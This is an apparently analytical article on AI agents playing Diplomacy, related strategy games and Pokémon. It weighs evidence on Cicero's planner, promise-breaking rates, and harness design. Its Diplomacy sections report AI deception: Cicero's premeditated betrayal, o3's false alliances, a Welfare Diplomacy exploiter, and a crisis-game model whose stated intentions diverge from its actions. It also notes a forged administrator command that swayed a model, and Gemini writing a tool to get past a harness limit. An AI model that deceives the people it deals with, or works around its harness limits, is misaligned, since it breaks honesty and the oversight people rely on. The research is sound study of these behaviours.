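In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player who holds 18 of them wins outright. Each turn, every army or fleet gets one order, such as holding its position, moving to a neighbouring region or supporting another unit. All players submit their orders at the same time, and there are no dice. If one unit attacks another and neither has support, nothing moves, so players usually need someone else's help to advance.

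Before the spring and autumn turns of each game year, players negotiate privately in pairs. They can promise anything, and no rule makes them keep their word.

Suppose Germany wants Sweden, which a single Russian fleet defends. Germany and England agree that England's fleet in Norway will support a German attack on Sweden in spring, and that Germany's army in the Ruhr will support an English attack on Belgium in autumn. Germany benefits first, so in autumn it has to remember its promise, which the board doesn't show, and still have an army in position to help. Germany might do better that turn by using the army for itself, but that would give England a reason to retaliate, and England would have a fleet next to Sweden and years of play in which to do so.

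### From prediction to message

Cicero consists of a planner that chooses moves and a language model that writes messages. It recomputes its plan every time it sends or receives a message.

Cicero starts by predicting how likely each player is to make each possible move, using a model trained on human games that reads the board and Cicero's conversations. On its own, this model is easily misled by messages. Meta's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), gives the example of a rival who writes, "I'm glad we agreed that you will move your unit out of Paris!" In the training games, such messages appeared only after a real agreement. A system that only imitated people might therefore leave Paris even if it had made no such agreement and the move was a mistake.

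The planner corrects for this by assuming that players want a good result but also tend to play as people normally do. Formally, it assumes that each player i tries to maximise

Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

where

- πᵢ is player i's policy, a probability for each set of orders the player could give, and π₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's policies;
- uᵢ is the score player i can expect if everyone follows these policies;
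- τᵢ is the policy that the imitation model predicts for player i;
- D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far πᵢ departs from τᵢ and is zero when they are the same;
- λ sets the size of the penalty for departing from human-like play.

Suppose England has promised not to attack, and the imitation model gives a 90% chance that England will keep its word. Attacking would raise England's expected share of the final score by five percentage points. If λ is 0.1, the planner puts the chance of an attack at about 15%. If λ is 0.01, the chance rises to about 94%. According to the paper's supplement, Cicero uses a range of values, starting from six between 0.001 and 0.3, because it is uncertain how closely a rival will follow what the conversation suggests. Cicero can therefore discount a promise that goes against a rival's interests without classifying the message as a lie or not.

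Because conversations are private, Cicero runs this calculation separately for each rival, using only the messages the two have exchanged. It then combines the six predictions and looks for its best reply to them.

When Cicero chooses its own orders, it adds a small bonus (λ = 0.003) for moves that fit its conversations. The bonus mostly decides between moves of similar value. For example, if the imitation model assigns one move ten times the probability of another, Cicero will still choose the less likely move if that adds more than about 0.7 percentage points to its expected score.

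The chosen orders become part of Cicero's "intent", which also includes the orders it seeks from the recipient of its message. From the orders the recipient might plausibly give, Cicero picks those that help Cicero most. The language model then writes a message that matches the intent. To train it, Bakhtin and colleagues labelled the messages from about 40,000 human games with the moves that each message implied. Experts judged 93% of Cicero's messages consistent with its plan, compared with 83% for a version given the state of the game but not the intent.

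Finally, Cicero filters the messages. Sixteen classifiers detect nonsense, and in tournament games they rejected 53% of what the language model wrote. Another filter removes messages that make Cicero's intended orders seem less likely, and another sometimes removes messages that would give a rival useful information. The team also wrote simple rules against loops, because dull messages tended to lead to more dull messages. Cicero can't repeat a message word for word within a turn or send two very short messages in a row to the same player.

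### The 2022 trial

Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league between August and October 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn. Games ended after eight game years. Players shared the points in proportion to the square of the number of centres they held, so a player with twice as many centres as another scored four times as much.

Cicero averaged 25.8% of the score, and the six opponents in each game split the rest, averaging 12.4% each. Cicero's average was about 1.8 times an equal share, which would be 14.3%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

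This was a remarkable result for 2022, when language models were much weaker than they are now. Cicero's language model had only 2.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. But the short turns probably helped. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that time pressure made players less likely to recognize Cicero's mistakes as a machine's, and they expected longer negotiations to be harder for it. The players also didn't know they were facing an AI. In the team's earlier experiments with a version of the game without messages, several people had tried to identify the AI so they could attack it.

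### The dispute over honesty

Meta presented honesty as one of Cicero's strengths. Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", and Meta's project page has a video titled "Using honesty as a tactic". The design partly supports this claim. When Cicero discusses its moves for the current turn, the language model works from the orders the planner intends to give at that moment. The planner never chooses a false statement because it would be useful.

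Park, Goldstein and colleagues argued in *AI deception* (2024) that Cicero deceived people anyway. Their 2023 preprint describes a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England that it would defend it against any invasion there, and told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated because Cicero had already planned the attack when it made its promise to England. In another game, Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, it said it had expected Russia to attack first. On another occasion, after a ten-minute outage, it told a player that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

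Cicero's mention of a girlfriend was probably not part of any strategy. Players in the training games often chatted about their lives, and the language model tended to invent similar details. Meta's team had blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce this. The attack on Russia doesn't prove that Cicero lied, because it may have planned to keep the agreement at first and later found a better move.

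The North Sea case is harder to explain away. Cicero recalculates its intent after every message, so it could have dropped the plan to attack and then returned to it. Or the language model could have written a message that contradicted the plan and the filter missed it, since the filter caught only 65% of such messages in a small test. The conversation alone can't settle which happened, because it doesn't show what Cicero intended when it wrote to England.

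This uncertainty matters little to Park and colleagues, who define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth, whether or not the system has beliefs of its own. But a few selected conversations can't show how often Cicero caused false beliefs, so they can't establish that it did so systematically.

### Winning without persuading

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports how often Cicero and human players broke commitments. The researchers ran 24 games in which two to four people played and Cicero filled the remaining places. Turns lasted ten minutes, and everyone knew that AI players were present. Software compared the moves that players promised with the orders they gave. It flagged 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people as broken commitments, and 1.5% of people's messages to each other.

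That would make Cicero more reliable than the human players, but only about half of the flagged cases were real, and the software couldn't detect a broken promise of a general alliance. The players trusted Cicero less than they trusted each other, marking 14.4% of its messages as lies, against 7.1% of messages from other people. But they were poor at detecting lies. Of the 45 lies players admitted telling other people, the recipients identified only five.

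To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked people to enter their planned orders before negotiating. An attempt at persuasion counted as successful if the recipient made a suggested move that was not in their original plan. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, while Cicero succeeded in 10.9%. Part of the gap may be due to prejudice rather than skill. Players got better at identifying Cicero as the games went on, and someone who recognises a rival as a machine may be less willing to take its advice. The 2022 trial avoided this problem because players didn't know an AI was playing, but it didn't measure persuasion.

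Cicero still won 20 of the 24 games. It filled 99 of the 168 places, so it would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. Its advantage over people varied with the power it played. As Austria, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 centres and people with 1.0, but as Italy, Cicero averaged 4.1 and people 3.9.

In a separate test, copies of Cicero played 180 games against each other. In each game, three of the seven copies could send messages and four were silent. The messages were Cicero's normal ones, only those about moves, or random ones from old games. The better of the first two options added about 0.2 centres compared with random messages, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres.

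*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) concludes from this work that Cicero succeeded mainly through strategy. That seems right, but the games between copies don't show that conversation was useless against people. All seven copies had the same planner, which was good at predicting what the others would do. A human player who gets only silence or random messages from a neighbour may well decide to attack.

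### What the planner remembered

Cicero's language model could not have held a whole game in its context window, which was limited to 2,048 tokens and had to include the state of the game as well as the conversation. Cicero sent and received an average of 292 messages per game, which would have filled the window at just seven tokens each. The model often contradicted its own earlier messages, and the filters didn't catch every case. In an example that Meta published, Cicero asked Italy to move to Venice and then contradicted that request.

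Much of Cicero's consistency therefore came from the planner, which recalculated its intentions from the current board and conversation. This also made it easier to recover from mistakes. If Cicero's language model wrote something false about the position, the planner still had an accurate board to work from, and a bad intention could disappear at the next recalculation. In the first Vending-Bench study, by contrast, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly declared its business closed and treated this as fact for hundreds of messages.

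The board doesn't show who owes whom a favour. Cicero's planner simulates only the current turn, then uses a learned estimate of how good the resulting position is for each player. The estimate is based on the board and recent orders, not messages, so if those are the same, it gives the same value whether England trusts Germany or feels cheated.

If Cicero played Germany in the earlier example, its promise about Belgium could affect its autumn orders only through the models that read the conversation. The promise would still have to be in the text those models receive, and even then, a slightly better use of the army could outweigh it. Cicero recalculated its moves every turn, so a long alliance could last only if each new calculation supported it. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero did not model how its messages would affect its relationships over the rest of the game.

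The planner also limited Cicero to Diplomacy, because Meta's team trained the planner on records of about 125,000 human games and then in games against itself. A shopkeeper agent has no planner trained this way, and neither do the general-purpose models that Duffy and colleagues later had play Diplomacy.

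## General-purpose language models playing Diplomacy

Duffy and colleagues built a harness that lets general-purpose language models play full-press Diplomacy without training for the game. The harness describes the game to each model in text and includes the model's own earlier plans, so an alliance lasts largely because the model keeps restating it in those plans.

### The game as text

For each of the model's units, the harness lists who is nearby, which regions border it and the shortest routes to enemy units and to centres the model doesn't hold. An Italian player might read that its army is in Venice, with an Austrian fleet in neighbouring Trieste and an Austrian army three moves away in Vienna. The harness also lists each unit's legal moves, but not the ways it could support another power's units, which the model has to work out itself.

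The seven models negotiate first, in three rounds in the main tests. They all write at the same time, privately or to everyone. Each model then summarises the talks in a private diary, notes which moves it has agreed to and whether it intends to make them, and updates its goals. It also rates every rival on a five-step scale from enemy to ally. Each model is instructed to pass on whatever matters to its "future self", because it won't see the full negotiation log when it chooses its orders. If a model gives an invalid order or takes more than 30 seconds, the harness tries again and, if that fails, makes the unit hold its position.

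### Scores from 2025

Even models with 24 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer, finished full games for about a dollar each. To compare models, Duffy and colleagues had each one play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model of that size. Games ended by the in-game year 1925 at the latest. The published scores cover 12 models, or 240 games.

The score adds the last year France was alive, the number of centres it held and, if it won, the number of years left. The published figures make sense only if years are counted from 1900. A France that survives to 1925 with ten centres therefore scores 25 + 10 = 35, and one that wins in 1915 with 18 centres scores 25 + 18 + 10 = 53.

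OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2 points, followed by Kimi K2 with 40.6. Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google, came last with 29.4. The top six models were within about three points of each other, with margins of error of roughly three points either way, so their order means little. Survival alone is worth 25 points, so Gemma's average is what France, which starts with three centres, would score by finishing with four or five. Newer models have since replaced all the leaders.

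Between 6% and 14% of orders were invalid. Most models gave more invalid orders as they gained units, though o3 barely did. A model that makes more mistakes in 1920 than in 1902 hasn't necessarily become less coherent, because it also has more units to command and a longer description to read.

Exchanging messages may have hurt o3's performance. When Duffy and colleagues repeated the test without messages, o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points instead of 0.65. They suggest that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its allies. Kimi K2 may also have benefited from its threats, which it could not make without messages.

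### What the prompt changed

Weaker models often ordered their units to hold, which rarely wins anything. The researchers rewrote the instructions three times, ending with slogans such as "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE". Holds fell from 58.9% to 24.1% of the orders given by Mistral-Small, another 24-billion-parameter model. With the most aggressive version, Devstral-Small won nine of ten games as France, up from three of ten with the basic prompt. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few games.

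The description of the board mattered too. Devstral-Small gave more successful orders when the harness repeated its possible moves in a short list and added examples of support orders. It also did better when the harness left out orders from earlier turns, because these tended to influence models. However, that history shows who attacked whom, and counting successful orders wouldn't show whether removing it made the model worse at remembering its enemies.

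### Replaying one moment

Duffy and colleagues tested many of these changes with a method they call Critical State Analysis, which replays a single turn 30 to 120 times. A full game to 1930 has about 60 turns of orders, and the descriptions grow as players build units, so replaying one turn takes about an eightieth as many tokens as a full game. An experiment with 120 replays cost less than $10.

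In one experiment, the replay began in spring 1920 with Turkey facing six hostile powers, all played by Mistral-Small. Turkey had one round of talks to improve its standing, using a method of persuasion the researchers chose. Lies and sincere apologies worked better on Mistral-Small than reasoning or appeals to empathy and fairness. A forged command from an administrator shifted the model's ratings more than twice as far as the most effective argument, honest or dishonest.

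The method works well for comparing prompts, but it removes much of the long-horizon test. A rival that changes its rating of Turkey from "enemy" to "neutral" may still attack next turn or forget the conversation within a year. Every replay also starts from the same intact record of the game, so the method does not test whether a model would have lost track of its alliances by 1920.

### Planned betrayal and forgotten promises

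Like the broken truces in the vending arena, a broken promise in Diplomacy may be part of a coherent plan or a sign that the model lost track, and the orders can look the same either way.

To measure promise-keeping, Duffy and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, find promises in France's messages and check them against France's next orders. They tested four models in eight games each. Overall, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51%. The rates depended heavily on what the model had promised.

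| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Mistral-Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

Duffy and colleagues think models break the promises that would most limit their freedom. I̶n̶competence would produce much the same pattern.

A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, and many models held their units more than half the time. To keep a promise of support, it has to write a correct order that the harness doesn't list for it. If it tries to give support but writes the order incorrectly, its unit holds, and the judge may count the promise as broken.

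Broken promises of defence and neutrality are better evidence that a model chose to break its word, because breaking one usually requires an attack. The models also differ more on these promises. Kimi broke about half of its defence promises and Gemini a fifth. These figures are rough, because repeated runs of the judge agreed only moderately in a check on 50 messages. The judge also looked only at the next set of orders, so the rates don't measure whether a model keeps a promise over several game years.

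The diary can help distinguish a planned betrayal from a lapse. Suppose Germany promises to support an English attack on Belgium but then uses its army elsewhere. If Germany wrote beforehand that it wouldn't keep the promise, the betrayal was planned. If it wrote that it would help, it either changed its mind or made a mistake. If the diary doesn't mention the promise, Germany probably lost track of it. GPT-4o also had to label each broken promise as strategic, opportunistic, made under pressure or "chaotic", meaning without strategic reason, but the published rates combine all four categories.

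In one of the study's examples, Kimi K2, playing France, demanded in autumn 1906 that Italy pull back two armies. Italy complied, but France invaded anyway in spring 1908. Duffy and colleagues call this calculated. The diary entry they quote shows that Kimi planned the attack, since it explains how moving from Tuscany to Rome would disrupt Italy. But the entry doesn't mention the agreement, so it doesn't show that Kimi remembered its promise or had meant to break it in 1906.

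To help determine whether a model broke a promise partly because it forgot it, researchers could save the game just before the betrayal and replay it with and without a reminder of the promise in the diary. If the model kept its word much more often with the reminder, forgetting was probably part of the cause.

### The public games

Duffy had already launched a public version in June 2025 with the media company Every. According to Every's *AI Diplomacy*, 18 models took part, seven at a time, and each could send up to five messages per negotiation phase. A newsletter text on ElevenReader reports dozens of games, each lasting up to 36 hours.

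The models seemed to behave very differently. The newsletter describes o3 keeping up false alliances for dozens of turns before betraying its partners. According to the makers' launch note on Product Hunt, *AI Diplomacy*, Claude Opus 4 refused to betray anyone, even when it was losing. DeepSeek's R1 opened one game by threatening to burn a rival's fleet.

An alliance that ends in betrayal may have begun without any plan to break it, so only o3's private notes from the early turns could show that it intended the betrayal from the start. If o3 did plan its betrayals dozens of turns ahead, this would be one of the best examples of long-horizon coherence in any game.

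A few dozen games are also too few to establish a model's character. If there were 36 games, each model played 14 on average, or two as each country, and the country matters a great deal in Diplomacy. The makers also picked the most striking stories. Alfaro, in *A Programmer Had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, and Other AI Models Play*, calls the games a Rorschach test that partly exposed viewers' own projections. The prompt also has a large influence. The standard instructions in the later harness tell every power to "expand aggressively", so a model's threats don't come purely from its temperament.

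The later study supports Claude Opus 4's reputation for peacefulness better than o3's for ruthlessness. Most models rated their rivals as more hostile the more centres they themselves held, but Claude Opus 4 didn't. As its army grew, o3 stayed on good terms with its neighbours and may have spared its allies. However, it faced much weaker opponents in that study and may have had less need to deceive them.

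### Welfare Diplomacy

A preference for peace is a handicap in standard Diplomacy, where only one player can win. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changes the rules to reward peace. Each winter, players earn one point for every centre they hold beyond their number of units, so a player with six centres earns nothing with six units but four points with two. The game ends after a fixed number of years, and each player tries to collect as many points as possible.

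In Welfare Diplomacy, all players do well if they all disarm, but a disarmed player's territory is easy to seize. Mukobi and colleagues proved that, in a simplified version of the game, early disarmament can be stable if the other players would punish anyone who rearmed and attacked. Players therefore need to keep the peace for years of game time while staying ready to fight.

In ten-year games against copies of themselves, the 2023 models GPT-4 and Claude 2 earned more than players who moved at random, and GPT-4 did better than Claude 2. The researchers then added an exploiter, which behaved like GPT-4 until the other players had few units left or three years had passed. It then switched to a program trained to play Diplomacy without messages and seized the others' supply centres. Near the end of the game, it disarmed again to collect points.

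Even a single exploiter profited. Mukobi and colleagues describe the victims as "extremely dovish and credulous" because they kept disarming beside an openly hostile neighbour and attributing peaceful motives to it. The victims stuck to their plan even when the facts changed. The evidence is thin, with five games per condition and only one game per set of exploiters, and the models are long out of date.

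### Newer models and the end of the game

Results for newer models are sparse. CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena*, a leaderboard of public results, ranks Gemini 3 Pro first with 60%, o3 second with 58% and Claude Opus 4.5 fourth with 57%. These are rescaled scores, not win rates, and the leaderboard gives no details of how the games were played. If the scores are comparable, Diplomacy performance barely improved between o3 and the leading models of late 2025, while scores in the vending simulation rose quickly.

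Researchers have studied whether language models win at Diplomacy more than whether they keep their promises. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes that many studies concentrate on the outcome and neglect the negotiations.

Simpler games offer some evidence about how models behave near the end of a game, when a betrayed partner has little time to retaliate. 404 Media's *Gemini Is Strict and Punitive While ChatGPT Is Catastrophically Cooperative, Researchers Say* describes a study in which models repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with a partner or betray them. Gemini models nearly always mentioned how many rounds were left and became more selfish when few remained. OpenAI's models paid little attention to the number of rounds left and were much less likely to betray a partner near the end.

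Deadlines had a different effect on GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model, in a simulated nuclear crisis. In *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), models publicly announced an intention and then chose an action, which could be different. According to Tom's Guide's *Quand nos IA simulent une crise nucléaire, elles mentent, bluffent*, GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a time limit but 75% of those with one. Claude Sonnet 4's actions matched its announcements while the stakes were low, but stopped matching them once nuclear weapons were involved. The three models played only 21 games in total, so each percentage is based on a handful of games. But deception is easier to identify here than in Diplomacy, because the model chooses its announcement and its action in the same turn and has little opportunity to forget what it announced.

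The most recent evidence comes from Blood on the Clocktower, a game in which a secret evil team tries to kill the other players before they find its leader. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) reports that models now carry out elaborate schemes together and bluff on the spot to protect them, but that they are still limited in long-horizon strategy.

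## Pokémon: hundreds of hours in one game

A full game of Diplomacy takes about 60 turns of orders, while a language model playing Pokémon has no deadline and may make tens of thousands of decisions in one game. In *Pokémon Red* and *Blue*, two nearly identical games from 1996, the player explores a fictional region, catches creatures called Pokémon and trains them to fight. To finish, the player must win badges from eight gym leaders, cross a cave called Victory Road and beat a final series of opponents.

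Children finish the game in tens of hours, according to HK01's *小孩輕鬆通關AI竟卡關Pokémon四天？*. The fights are fairly simple, but the game requires long plans. For example, a Pokémon needs the move Strength to push the boulders in Victory Road. The player gets Strength in exchange for a set of gold teeth found much earlier in the Safari Zone, a wildlife park. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 left the teeth behind and had to go back for them much later, though it used its notes to get there quickly.

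The game also gives little feedback. Inside a maze, a player one door from the exit sees much the same thing as a player on the wrong floor. An agent can stay stuck for weeks because Pokémon lets a player walk in circles without penalty, whereas a vending agent that stops working eventually goes bankrupt.

### Three streams, three harnesses

David Hershey of Anthropic began building Claude Plays Pokémon as a side project in 2024. At first, it was a big deal when the model left the hero's house and found the professor who starts the story, according to Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*. Hershey began streaming the project publicly in February 2025. Mint's *How playing Pokémon became the ultimate test of AI’s intelligence* reports that independent developers then built similar streams for Google's and OpenAI's models, and later got some support from the companies.

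| Run | What the model gets | Maps and navigation | How it keeps its history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Plays Pokémon | Screenshots, plus text read from the game's memory | Navigation tool, walkable tiles highlighted | Summaries and the model's own notes |
| Gemini Plays Pokémon (2025) | Text from the game's memory, partly overlaid on a screenshot | Map of explored areas, helpers for routes and boulder puzzles | Summary every 100 turns |
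| GPT Plays Pokémon (GPT-5) | Lists of goals, items and Pokémon | Minimap | Minimap helps it remember places |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic's own run) | Screenshots only | None | Unpublished |

The Gemini harness gave the most help. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) reprints Google's description of it. Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini reviewed the first one's play and pointed out hallucinations. Two more copies planned routes and solved boulder puzzles. According to Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the route planner usually found paths of up to 50 actions, and occasionally 150.

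Mein-MMO's *ChatGPT has been playing Pokémon on the GameBoy for a week* describes the minimap and the lists in GPT-5's run. Claude's harness has changed often. Hershey removed a critic model and some visual hints, and later added tools for zooming in and saving screenshots.

### From the third gym to the end of the game

| Model | Game | Result | Reported length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Red | Reached the area of the third gym | About 35,000 actions |
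| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Blue | Finished | 406 hours |
| o3 | Red | Finished | 18,184 steps |
| GPT-5 | Red | Finished | 6,470 steps |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Crystal | Finished | 17 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Red | Eight badges, stuck in Victory Road | About 200,000 steps |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Red | Stuck in Victory Road | 30,000 steps to get there |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Red | Finished in May 2026 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | FireRed | Finished by June 2026 | Unpublished |

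The 406 hours for Gemini 2.5 Pro come from *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026), and the step counts for the two OpenAI models come from TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*. The figure for Opus 4.5 is the sum of the four longest stretches listed in the LessWrong post.

These numbers can't be used to rank the models, because a step is one decision by the model and some harnesses allow many more button presses per decision than others. Opus 4.7 could queue longer sequences of button presses than earlier Claude models, and a commenter on the LessWrong post suspects that it pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress.

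The clearest gain within the Claude series came before any Claude model finished the game. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about a seventh of the steps that Opus 4.5 needed. It then got stuck there for months because it didn't recognise the switches it had to push boulders onto. The post attributes this to poor vision. One commenter disagrees, pointing out that Opus 4.6 sometimes noted that the tile looked different but dismissed it as "floor decoration". The commenter's explanation is that the agent failed to consider an obvious candidate for the switch.

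Opus 4.7 recognised the switches and solved the puzzles. It was also quicker to try something else when it got stuck, which helped inside a puzzle but wasted time elsewhere. For example, when it had trouble in a dark tunnel, it left to get a move that lights up caves, although its harness already highlighted the walkable tiles. An agent on a long task can give up too soon or persist too long.

### Fifty thousand steps in one office building

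Opus 4.5 took 29,000 steps to reach Silph Co., an office building with many floors, and then spent just over 50,000 steps inside it. To get through, a player needs a key card that lies on the ground in an out-of-the-way part of the building. The harness marked objects with a small label, but Opus 4.5 treated items on the ground as worthless and often missed them entirely. It searched the floors again and again for weeks. It rarely saw the card, and when it did, it often mistook it for an irrelevant character. It eventually picked the card up on one trip, for no apparent reason.

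The agent kept its goal throughout those weeks. Searching every floor was a good plan, but the agent had already ruled out the right answer, so more searching couldn't help. It also had trouble remembering what it had searched. The next big obstacle was a ruined mansion where switches open and close barriers. It took 112,000 steps because Opus 4.5 couldn't work out which switch moved which barrier.

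Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated itself for a different reason. The model accepts more than a million tokens, but when its context grew well beyond 100,000, it tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. Google calls this observation anecdotal, though it fits the results from YC-Bench, where models did worse with longer histories.

### A false note that lasted 1,800 turns

The clearest case of a false belief preserved in an agent's notes comes from a small model that an independent developer, qingze, ran on a home-built harness. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* describes how the harness shows the model a screenshot and its own notes at every turn. Every 20 turns, the harness replaces the older history with a summary, but the notes stay unchanged until the model rewrites them.

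In an early run, the model wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes. A character in Pokémon may fail to move because it faces a wall or because a menu is open, and either problem takes a few button presses to solve. But the model reread its note every turn and relied on it rather than on the screen. This continued for more than 1,800 turns, until the developer, qingze, abandoned the run. At the pace of qingze's later run with Fable 5, that many turns would take about six hours.

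Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the same kind of mistake when it declared its vending business closed. The error was even less excusable in Pokémon, since the model could check against every new screenshot.

The persistence that made this note harmful also makes notes useful. Fable 5 wrote down that a player can only cross ledges downwards. The note remained through dozens of summaries, and the model never wasted time on a ledge again. Opus 4.6, by contrast, lost a useful note. It once recorded what a Victory Road switch looked like, which helped with later puzzles, but then deleted the note while tidying its memory.

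After the failed run, qingze added an instruction to treat notes as past guesses and to retest any claim of being stuck. In a later run, Fable 5 didn't get trapped this way, but it is a much stronger model, so the run doesn't show whether the instruction helped.

### Worse play under threat

According to HK01, Google also found that Gemini reasoned worse when its Pokémon fainted, as though it had panicked. Karten and colleagues saw a similar pattern in separate tests of Pokémon battles, where weaker models made further mistakes after a small tactical error and lost games they could still have won.

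"Panic" here is a description of how the model plays, not a claim about feelings. The link is also hard to interpret, because a player whose team is badly hurt is in a harder position and would make more mistakes anyway. Researchers could separate the effect of panic from that of the harder position by giving a model the same navigation problem with a healthy team and with an injured one.

On a long task, a rash escape can set an agent back much further than the danger it was escaping. Some Pokémon can learn Dig, a move that takes the player out of a cave. Earlier Claude models used it when they got confused and desperate, which reset the puzzles they had solved. Opus 4.7 happened to have no Pokémon that could learn Dig, and it threw the move away to make room in its bag. Viewers disagree about how much that luck mattered, since its notes let it solve the puzzles again quickly.

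In qingze's run, Fable 5 responded in a more orderly way to a milder emergency. When its best Pokémon was running out of moves, the model wrote a plan to avoid all battles and tall grass until it reached the next healing centre.

### Do completions measure the harness?

The early completions depended heavily on engineering. The developer of Gemini's harness adjusted it during the first run. In his FAQ, quoted in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, he argued that helping Gemini wasn't cheating because the project was still in development. According to the project's page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), he then started a second, uninterrupted run, but it used all the improvements he had already made. He also removed the images for part of the game, and Gemini played about as well without them. It was therefore relying on the text that the harness extracted from the game's memory,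 so its success is poor evidence that it could read the screen.

Downing (2026), in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*, reports a developer's claim that Jev, which isn't a language model, finished the game in under a week with help. Jev only had to pick from a list of choices, and Claude Opus 5 coached it when it got stuck.

Karten and colleagues organised a competition to separate the two influences. From July 2025, teams entered agents that played *Pokémon Emerald* up to the first gym as fast as possible, and the game kept running while the agent was thinking. Only six of the 22 teams with valid entries reached all 15 milestones. Frontier models without a harness made almost no progress because they wandered or repeated failed actions. The same models struggled in ordinary coding harnesses such as Claude Code, where they often misjudged how far they had got.

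| Player | Time to the first gym |
|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner | 18 min |
| Winning team (trained neural network) | 40 min |
| Average human | 1 h 22 min |
| Best team using a language model throughout | 1 h 29 min |
| Gemini 3 Flash in the organisers' harness | About 2 h 24 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the organisers' harness | 6 h 25 min to 20 h 45 min |

The winning team used a language model only to divide up the task and write initial scripts, then trained a fast network to play. The last two rows are more useful for measuring coherence, because the models used the same harness and their results still differed widely. Some of that gap comes from thinking speed, since the game kept running while the models were thinking.

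In *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*, Gemini's developer describes a similar comparison over a whole game. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory*, Gemini 3 Pro finished *Crystal*, a later game in the series, in 17 days, while Gemini 2.5 Pro won only four badges. The newer model also wrote its own tool to get around a limit on button presses. When a model can extend its harness like this, the distinction between model and harness becomes less clear.

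The objection is much weaker in 2026 because models now finish with far less help. About two months before Opus 4.7's win, Gemini completed *Blue* without the minimap or the ready-made helpers, though it could still write programs to find paths. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* announced that Fable 5 had beaten *FireRed*, a 2004 remake of *Red*, using only raw screenshots.

Anthropic gave no step count, cost or number of attempts, so qingze tried to replicate the run with a harness that offered only screenshots, buttons, summaries and notes. Fable 5 won the first of eight badges after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40. The result makes Anthropic's claim more believable, but it is a single run, and the hardest mazes come after the first badge. The agent also still needed the harness to preserve its memory, so the result doesn't show that a model can play without a harness.

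Today's leading models are still much slower than the fastest human players. *SpeedrunBench* (2026) measures how many frames of game time an agent needs to earn the first badge in *Blue*. Claude Opus 5 needed 160,021 frames, GPT-5.6 Sol needed 283,474 and Grok 4.6 needed 477,140. At about 60 frames a second, that is roughly 45 minutes for Opus 5 and more than two hours for Grok. The human record is about 11 minutes.

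### Games the models have read about

Guides to these games are widely available online, and the models have clearly learned from them. In qingze's run, Fable 5 wrote that it would have to collect "Oak's Parcel", 141 turns before it received the item. It used the English names even though the game was in Chinese and its instructions were not to rely on remembered Pokémon knowledge. A model that can recall the plot doesn't have to work out its distant goals, so the game tests less of its long-horizon planning.

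As a comparison, qingze ran Fable 5 on a Chinese version of *Crystal*, where the model had only a rough idea of the route. In 763 turns and three attempts, it never got past the first road, although it explored methodically and recorded what failed. The model may have done better on *FireRed* because it remembered that game better, but the first road in *Crystal* may also be harder to read from the screen. Gemini 3 Pro did finish *Crystal*, but with more help.

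Memorised guides help less with individual puzzles, where the Claude models spent most of their time. Sometimes what a model remembers is wrong for the game it is playing. In later Pokémon games, healing centres have red roofs and shops have blue ones. In the colour version of *Red* that Claude plays, every roof in Cerulean City is blue, so Opus 4.7 mistook a building labelled "Poké" for the shop and walked past it. Such mistakes would be common in a game with a rearranged map, and qingze plans to test Fable 5 on one.

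## Factorio, Civilization and Minecraft: building and planning without a fixed script

Factorio, Civilization and Minecraft don't have a set route like Pokémon's story, so an agent has to decide what to build and in what order. Models' training data includes writing about these games too, but no guide covers what to do next on a map that the game has just generated.

### Factorio: building by writing code

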